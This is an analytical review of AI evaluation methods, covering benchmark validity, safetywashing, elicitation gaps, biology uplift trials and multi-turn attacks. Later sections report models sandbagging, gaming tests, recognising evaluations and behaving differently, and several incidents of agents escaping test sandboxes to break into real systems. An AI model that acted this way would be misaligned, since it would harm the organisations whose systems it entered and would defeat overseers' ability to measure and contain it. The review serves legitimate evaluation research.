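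Barnett and Thiergart therefore go slightly too far when they say that a failure to find an ability isn't strong evidence of its absence "on its own". No test result can be interpreted on its own, and a failure can be strong evidence if the testers have independent reasons to trust their elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart's account of misuse suggests what those reasons might be. To rule out misuse, testers only need to find more of what the model can do than an attacker could. They can work with a version without safety training, or train the model for the dangerous task, and attackers can't do either unless they have the model's weights. The argument is most convincing when the attackers are amateurs. It is much weaker when the attacker is a government with its own specialists, and it mostly fails if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them.

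If the concern is that the model itself might act against its developers, testers can't rely on being better than an attacker, because the model might use abilities the testers never discovered or deliberately do badly on the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that tests of behaviour can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

Running more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a model passes the original release test and then a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 1.8 to about 0.8 per cent. If both tests use the same inadequate scaffolding, a dangerous model that passed the first will probably pass the second too, and the chance stays close to 1.8 per cent. A long list of passes in a system card may therefore be much weaker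 evidence than it appears.

Showing that a model has an ability doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, either. A model that answers 60 per cent of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart note that real tasks don't come from such a set. An attacker also has to choose a target and avoid detection. A test can therefore measure a skill accurately and still lead people to overestimate the harm that releasing the model would cause.

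### More than one decision

The worked example gives the company two choices, but companies usually have more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access (in which the model stays on the company's servers) among the alternatives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restricted release is worth +6 if the model is safe and −20 if it is dangerous. At a 4 per cent chance of danger, full release is still better, at 5.6 compared with 4.96. At 7.7 per cent, restricted release is worth 4 and full release only about 1.5. The test with 30 per cent false alarms was worthless when the only alternative was to withhold the model, but it is now worth about 0.77 because an alarm is enough to justify restricting the release.

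Each release option may also need its own test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing a model with and without its safeguards. If the unprotected model has dangerous abilities, the company should not publish its weights, because users could remove the safeguards. If the protected model also helps with dangerous requests, the company needs stronger safeguards before it releases the model in any form.

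Companies also have to decide what to fix first. Zhang and Esposito give the case of a firm with two faults in its agent and enough staff to repair only one. The firm will repair one of them whatever the test finds, but a test that identifies the worse fault is still valuable. If repairs took no time or money, the firm would fix both and the test would be worth nothing.

A result that doesn't affect one release may influence a later decision, such as how to train the next model, if it is still accurate by then. Zhang and Esposito examined human ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates to its software. They estimated that once an evaluation was about five weeks old, the uncertainty in a forecast based on it was as large as the biggest change they had observed after an update. The estimate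 is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt shifts. Tests of a model whose weights don't change may stay accurate for longer, but the Naptime result shows that an old failure can mislead even if the model stays the same.

Other people may value a test result that is useless to the company. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from releasing a dangerous model, or 10 out of a total of 100. Release would then be worthwhile for the company up to a 50 per cent chance of danger. A flag from the original test raises the chance to only 20 per cent, so the test would never change the company's decision. The same test is worth 1.44 to a regulator who counts all the harm and has the power to stop the release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), highly consequential decisions by both companies and governments about model releases rely partly on evaluations.

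Many people can also use the same published result. Jackson and colleagues advise health researchers to multiply the benefit per person by the number of people a decision will affect, now and in future. By the same reasoning, a test that is too expensive for one developer may be worthwhile if several governments and companies would act on it. But it is easy to exaggerate how many actually would.

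Research is harder to fit into this framework. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations can show how abilities develop with a model's size and training data, give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate, and give people in policy debates a shared point of reference. A scientist running such a test may have no particular decision in mind. For similar cases in public health, Jackson and colleagues treat the choice of which estimate to report as the decision. They measure a study's benefit by how much it reduces the estimate's variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. This lets researchers compare two proposed studies of the same quantity, but not judge whether either is worth the money, because variance and money are in different units.

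## Do the scores measure what they are named after?

To put a value on a test, a company has to assume that the test measures what its decision depends on. This is hard to check for a test of "reasoning", "honesty" or "safety", because nobody can observe those qualities directly and compare them with the score. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, and they call the property a good test needs "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the quality being studied.

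A psychologist with a new questionnaire for extraversion would check whether its questions cover everything people mean by the word, and whether high scorers behave in an outgoing way. The scores should also agree with those from other extraversion questionnaires (convergent validity) and shouldn't simply repeat the scores from an intelligence test (discriminant validity). Researchers have recently applied the last two checks to AI on a large scale, because these checks require only the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

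A score can be a valid measure of one ability but not of another. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems, to be a generally valid measure of how well models do grade-school maths. They were more doubtful that it measures "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the original questions.

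### What benchmark builders check

To find out how often builders take such care, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. Partly using a language model, they narrowed these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts answered the same questions about what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its builders concluded.

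Most of the papers (78 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but other researchers would dispute nearly half of the definitions. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. More than a quarter drew at least some questions from easily obtained material, which can subtly distort a score. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model copes with larger numbers. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

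These figures describe how carefully researchers built and defended their benchmarks, not how many scores are wrong. A benchmark with no stated definition may still rank models correctly. The experts' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review, including many of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards.

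*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their builders had specified in advance, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. In 79 per cent, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude joke and a bomb recipe as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 graded harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the grades.

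A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate speech, so it appears almost equally safe on both. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each type of request that the model didn't refuse by how common that type was in a large collection of real conversations. By this estimate, users would get harmful answers involving hate about six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm.

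Newer models are harder to test, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main developments of the preceding year. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

### Safety or general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary benchmarks didn't. The researchers scored 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so the researchers could combine the twelve scores into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (71 per cent). They then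 ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and compared this ranking with the one by capability. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on long texts | 0.89 |
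| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

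For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as safety progress. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then advertise that model as more honest.

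Their analysis of calibration shows how this can happen through the scoring formula alone. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence, *p* is how often it is right when it states that confidence, and E is the average over all its answers. Only the first part concerns calibration. Suppose one model always states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, and another does the same at 95 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model seems five times as well calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Among the chat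 models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure built from the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be relevant to safety. Stronger models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and people who rely on their answers benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties improve as models grow. They argue that safety researchers should therefore work on problems that growth won't solve, and that companies shouldn't claim credit for safety work they haven't done. They don't consider the WMDP benchmark safetywashing, because building a stronger model wouldn't improve its score. But WMDP scores correlate with capability more strongly than TruthfulQA scores do, though negatively, so a reader who already knows how capable a model is learns very little from either.

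Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues partly confirmed the result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using newer models and many more benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks where the models scored too closely together or formatting problems spoiled the ranking. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

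They were more critical of bias benchmarks than Ren and colleagues, who had cleared most of those they tested. In BBQ, the best known, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

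Capability benchmarks had a similar problem with their names. Models ranked about as similarly on tests of "knowledge" and tests of "reasoning" as they did on two tests of the same thing. The two kinds of test may therefore measure one general ability, even when a chart gives each its own bar.

For agents, which take actions with software tools, capability and safety are less closely linked. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), by Wang, Han and three other independent researchers, compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so models that knew more tended to behave worse in those scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, mentions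 preliminary signs that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave.

The link between knowledge and misbehaviour may not last, however. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Two safety benchmarks had also seemed to trade off against each other in their first seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 models (0.02). When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Most studies of this kind use a few dozen models, many from the same developers, so their exact correlations are less reliable than the broad pattern.

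### Tests that share a name

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between two safety benchmarks with the same label was frequently near zero or negative, whether the label was bias, refusal of harmful requests, or detection of unsafe content. The labels may be too broad. "Bias" may cover several things that needn't rise and fall together, like the five signs combined in the Apgar score, which doctors use for newborn babies. Even so, a buyer who reads that a model did well on one bias test can't assume it would do well on another.

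Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the qualities underlying eight safety benchmarks. Two of the authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The probability that a model gives the safe response is

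P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

Across the 134 models with complete results, out of 192 tested, a single "safety" ability explained only 47 per cent of the differences in benchmark scores. Three abilities explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, were closely correlated, at 0.89. Models that scored high on either test tended strongly to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering innocent requests that look harmful. A developer can therefore raise one safety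 score and lower another by making the model refuse more, and an average of all eight benchmarks would hide the change.

Two other benchmarks didn't group with the tests they were supposed to resemble. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but AdvBench grouped with a test about health and Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA. The scoring methods may explain part of this. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used a language model to judge the answers, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group searched the answers for matching text.

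Desai and colleagues found direct evidence that scoring methods matter this much. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-answer refusal tests. Among bias tests, too, the race and gender sections of one benchmark agreed more closely than two different benchmarks' measures of gender bias.

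A poor scoring rule can rank a model that shows no judgement above models that show some. In R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and label each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models they tested, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which recognised 97 per cent of the harmless records, scored only 0.70. A measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records would score the always-"unsafe" program at 0.5, the same as random guessing.

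AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can look well behaved. Of the 18 models that also completed R-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, yet it recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm does measure more than incompetence. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and those of a separate jailbreak test, as expected if both tests measure whether models obey harmful requests, though the uncertainty is large (from 0.17 to 0.97).

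Other tests ask a model what it would do without letting it act. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call these tests questionnaires and include ETHICS and the MACHIAVELLI text adventure games among them. They argue that treating the answers as a measure of safety requires assuming that a model's replies to short descriptions match its behaviour as an agent, and that this behaviour stays much the same across real situations.

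Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give several reasons to doubt the first assumption. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent inside a company would have to piece together the same fact from emails, chat messages and files that are mostly about other things. It would choose from everything it can do on a computer, rather than from two options on a list, and its actions would change what it saw next. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that only experiments can settle how far answers and actions differ. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* gives them some support, since in several of the benchmarks it covers, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

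### One model, several scores

Testers can get very different scores from the same model even on the same test, and the required answer format can be one reason. Bean and colleagues found that 21 per cent of benchmarks required structured output, such as a particular computer file format, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks by setting it out wrongly. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark project that had shown models some worked examples first. The rankings correlated at 0.25 on four benchmarks that accepted only an exact match, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Only three models were in both studies, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the researchers still dropped the four benchmarks because of it.

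Elicitation can make a much bigger difference. Meta built CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark on which scores rose from 5 to 100 per cent, as described earlier. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety practices, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the model Meta tested didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta was wrong to think its low scores had ruled them out. A company can reach a true conclusion from a bad test, and it may then trust the same test with a stronger model.

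In another case, two organisations tested the same model on the same tasks. RE-Bench, built by METR, measures how well models do AI research engineering. On a subset of it, Anthropic scored its own Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic scored the next version, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. The gap between the scores from the two organisations' set-ups was ten times as large as the apparent progress from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. There may have been a good reason for the gap, but Anthropic didn't explain it.

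A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can raise a score that much, since a model that solves a task 15 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. The higher score is the better guide if a user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a programmer can by running the code, and the lower one is better if a wrong answer looks just like a right one or if a failed attempt would expose an attacker.

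AI Lab Watch says it chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how far companies' scores fall short on average. Outsiders can't work that out because the companies keep most of their methods private. But the examples do show that elicitation errors can be larger than the differences companies report between models.

Cheating can move a score the other way. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and evaluators then have to decide how to count those runs. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 as intended, passes 30 by a trick and fails 20. Its score is 80 per cent if the tricks count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 71 per cent if the evaluators leave those tasks out. None of these is clearly the model's true ability, because it might have solved some of the 30 as intended if the trick hadn't been available.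 In a test of cheating, the 30 tricks would be the main result. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of such runs along with the score.

A model might also hide an ability or behave better than usual because it recognises a test, which is known as sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this from the pattern of answers, since getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong is suspicious even if the total looks normal. The researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, in some runs only for one kind of harm or after a trigger phrase. Their method caught at least 80 per cent of these selective cases, with a threshold that would also flag 10 per cent of honest models. If a model changed its behaviour evenly across every question, the pattern would look normal, and an auditor would need an earlier measurement for comparison.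 The models were also following simple instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch a model that chose its wrong answers carefully.

### Which uses survive

Benchmarks can still rank models roughly by general ability. Capability tests with different names and formats mostly agree on which models are stronger. This makes them poor at separating "knowledge" from "reasoning", but it also means their individual faults can't matter much to the overall order. The ranking is least reliable when models score close together or when companies produced the scores with their own set-ups.

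Safety rankings are reliable only for narrow questions, such as which models refuse harmful requests more often. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree well enough on this that either gives a fair idea of the answer. No ranking of models by overall safety has comparable support.

Large gains over time are also informative if the testers keep the tasks, tools and number of attempts the same. A rise from 10 to 80 per cent is far too big to be due to chance, though testers should use new questions to check that the model hasn't seen the answers. A rise of three points means much less. If a model scores 45 per cent on a test of 100 independent questions, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 55 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 42 to 48 per cent, but extra questions don't correct poor elicitation.

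A test has to meet a lower standard to show that a model can do something than to estimate how often it will. Harry Mayne, a co-author of *Measuring what Matters*, explains in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that one sound example is enough to make a threat worth studying. To decide how much money and effort it deserves, funders also need to know how likely the behaviour is in realistic use and how much harm it would do. A test of scheming can't be used to estimate that likelihood if it can't distinguish a model with bad aims from one that is following its instructions. Mayne concedes that frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources to AI safety than they misdirect. He still thinks that exaggeration damages the field's credibility, and that researchers can't tell whether a remedy works without a sound measure of the problem.

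These faults matter most when a model only narrowly passes a safety threshold. Suppose a company has decided that a score of 50 per cent on a hacking test calls for stronger safeguards, and its model scores 45. Sampling error alone could account for the difference. Better tools or more attempts could raise the score much further, as they did in the RE-Bench and Google DeepMind cases, and the company can't know how much until it tries them. A score just above the threshold is stronger evidence of ability, but the company still has to rule out leaked answers and cheating. Even a wide margin can mislead, since the first result on CyberSecEval 2 would have comfortably passed almost any threshold.

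## Do test results predict what happens outside the test?

Even when a well-built test gives an accurate score, people may be wrong about what the model will do outside the test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking the two questions that biologists learn to ask of any experiment: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? In her own field of biosecurity, testers mostly measure what a model knows about laboratory work, but governments and companies worry about what people could do in a laboratory with its help.

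### From the exam to the laboratory

By the summer of 2025, leading models did well on written questions about laboratory work. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave several of them 350 unpublished problems about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and every model beat the average human score of 40 per cent. But when OpenAI asked the models to correct 108 faulty laboratory protocols in their own words, rather than choose an answer from a list, the same card reports that they all scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

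In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

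The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They received a list of goals and an inventory of materials, some irrelevant, but no instruction except in safety. The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

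Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. They also got further with tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

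These results don't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers in this position should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter for safety, then test whether the data rule it out, instead of simply reporting "no significant difference".

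Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example, and the trial is evidence against an effect that large. A 2.6-fold increase is about the largest consistent with the trial's results, both for a typical task and for the whole sequence. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed unaided, an increase of that size would raise the figure to about 17 per cent, or from one person in 15 to one in six. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do, neither of which the trial measured.

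The trial also left out experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and may therefore get more from the same model. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The models are now old, since the trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with that year's models.

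Even so, the trial shows that a model can score high on expert questions and still give novices little practical help. The participants' records suggest some reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group placed its first orders sooner, but its orders were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the physical technique.

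Newer models are more capable, but the evidence about them is of a weaker kind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of an Anthropic system card, quotes an exercise in which teams prepared biology reports with Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These opinions about how much the model helped can't replace a count of who succeeds in the laboratory with and without it.

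Some developers now state this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the best on a virology test, but adds that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Vaccaro and colleagues propose running uplift trials on several models, working out how uplift varies with benchmark scores, and using the next model's scores to estimate its uplift. That would need many trials, and biology has so far had only one on this scale.

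### One question or a whole conversation

The novices in the laboratory could ask follow-up questions for weeks, but many safety tests grade a model's reply to a single message. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises relying on such tests. It explains that people extract harmful information gradually, so "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

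Its remedy is the simulated conversation described earlier, in which another AI model plays the user. This makes grading harder. As Business Standard reports, an AI grader may pass a harmful reply because it contains a warning, and Anthropic recommends checking such graders against human experts. The simulated user may also be more or less persistent than a real one.

Cisco, which sells computer security, measured how much the extra turns help an attacker. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models from five American companies, first with single malicious prompts and then with longer attacks that adapted to the model's replies. According to CFO Dive, single prompts succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks between 8 and 88 per cent.

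Repetition explains part of that increase. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has a 26 per cent chance of giving at least one in ten turns (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Repetition alone would raise every model's failure rate but leave their order the same. Conley and Chang found that the order changed, so a buyer couldn't correct for the problem by multiplying the single-prompt scores. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, but other testers can check whether the ranking changes.

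A transcript may also lack facts about the user that determine whether a reply is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected financial and health advice from three leading models and had another model, o3, rate its safety from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5, or "safe". When o3 also saw a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with problems such as debt, illness or isolation, it rated the same advice at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including as many as five facts about the user in the question didn't fully close the gap. The researchers hadn't formally checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

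### When a model recognises the test

Even a long, realistic conversation may not predict a model's behaviour if the model can tell that it is a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness at OpenAI in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

1. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style wording and standard file names often gave the tests away.
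2. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 1.2 per cent of transcripts from one group of alignment tests and 26.8 per cent from another, but in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations.
3. They searched for reasoning about how someone would check or grade the model's work, which they call metagaming. The rates were 62 and 76 per cent in the two groups of alignment tests and 0.12 per cent in real use.

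The first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. The other two detect a model's unprompted reasoning about whether it is being tested, but only if the model writes that reasoning down.

Anthropic therefore also examines a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, discusses the result for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. As cheema points out, the system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Testers could find out by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal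 them as tests.

Evaluation awareness usually weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test, but one that does something dangerous has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Suppose, as in the earlier release example, that 40 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 24 of them and no safe ones. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 4 to 1.6 per cent. If half of those 24 recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers it only to 2.8 per cent. A flag is still conclusive, because only dangerous models trigger it.

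This advantage depends on the test raising few false alarms. The original release test also flagged 10 per cent of safe models. If awareness halves the number of dangerous models that this test catches, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. Awareness can also cause false alarms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high metagaming rates that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might, for instance, treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though it overstated how often they failed.

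Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make them harder to recognise as tests, but doesn't expect realism alone to solve the problem.

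Researchers disagree about how much we can still learn from tests. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how models behave in other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when today's models cheat at a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

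### When a hacking test reached real systems

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability had effects outside the test. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their safeguards removed. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. The public had no access to either version. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the models had become focused on solving the test and had tried to access information about it.

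The benchmark score alone would have shown only how many of the set tasks the models completed, and cheating could have made even that number misleading. OpenAI's report of the attack showed that the models could break into a real company's systems and would go far beyond their assignment to do it. The attack also revealed that the laboratory's isolation had failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

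Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Test scores alone would not have given anyone a reason to look for these cases.

In November Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether agents leave an isolated environment when they can. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened environment, with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that across more than 1,700 such scenarios, recent Claude models looked or reached outside 21 to 32 per cent of the time. When the instructions described the environment and its rules, the rate fell to about 2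 per cent or less. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that these rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. Estimating that would require knowing how often real tasks offer such a temptation and how often users state the rules.

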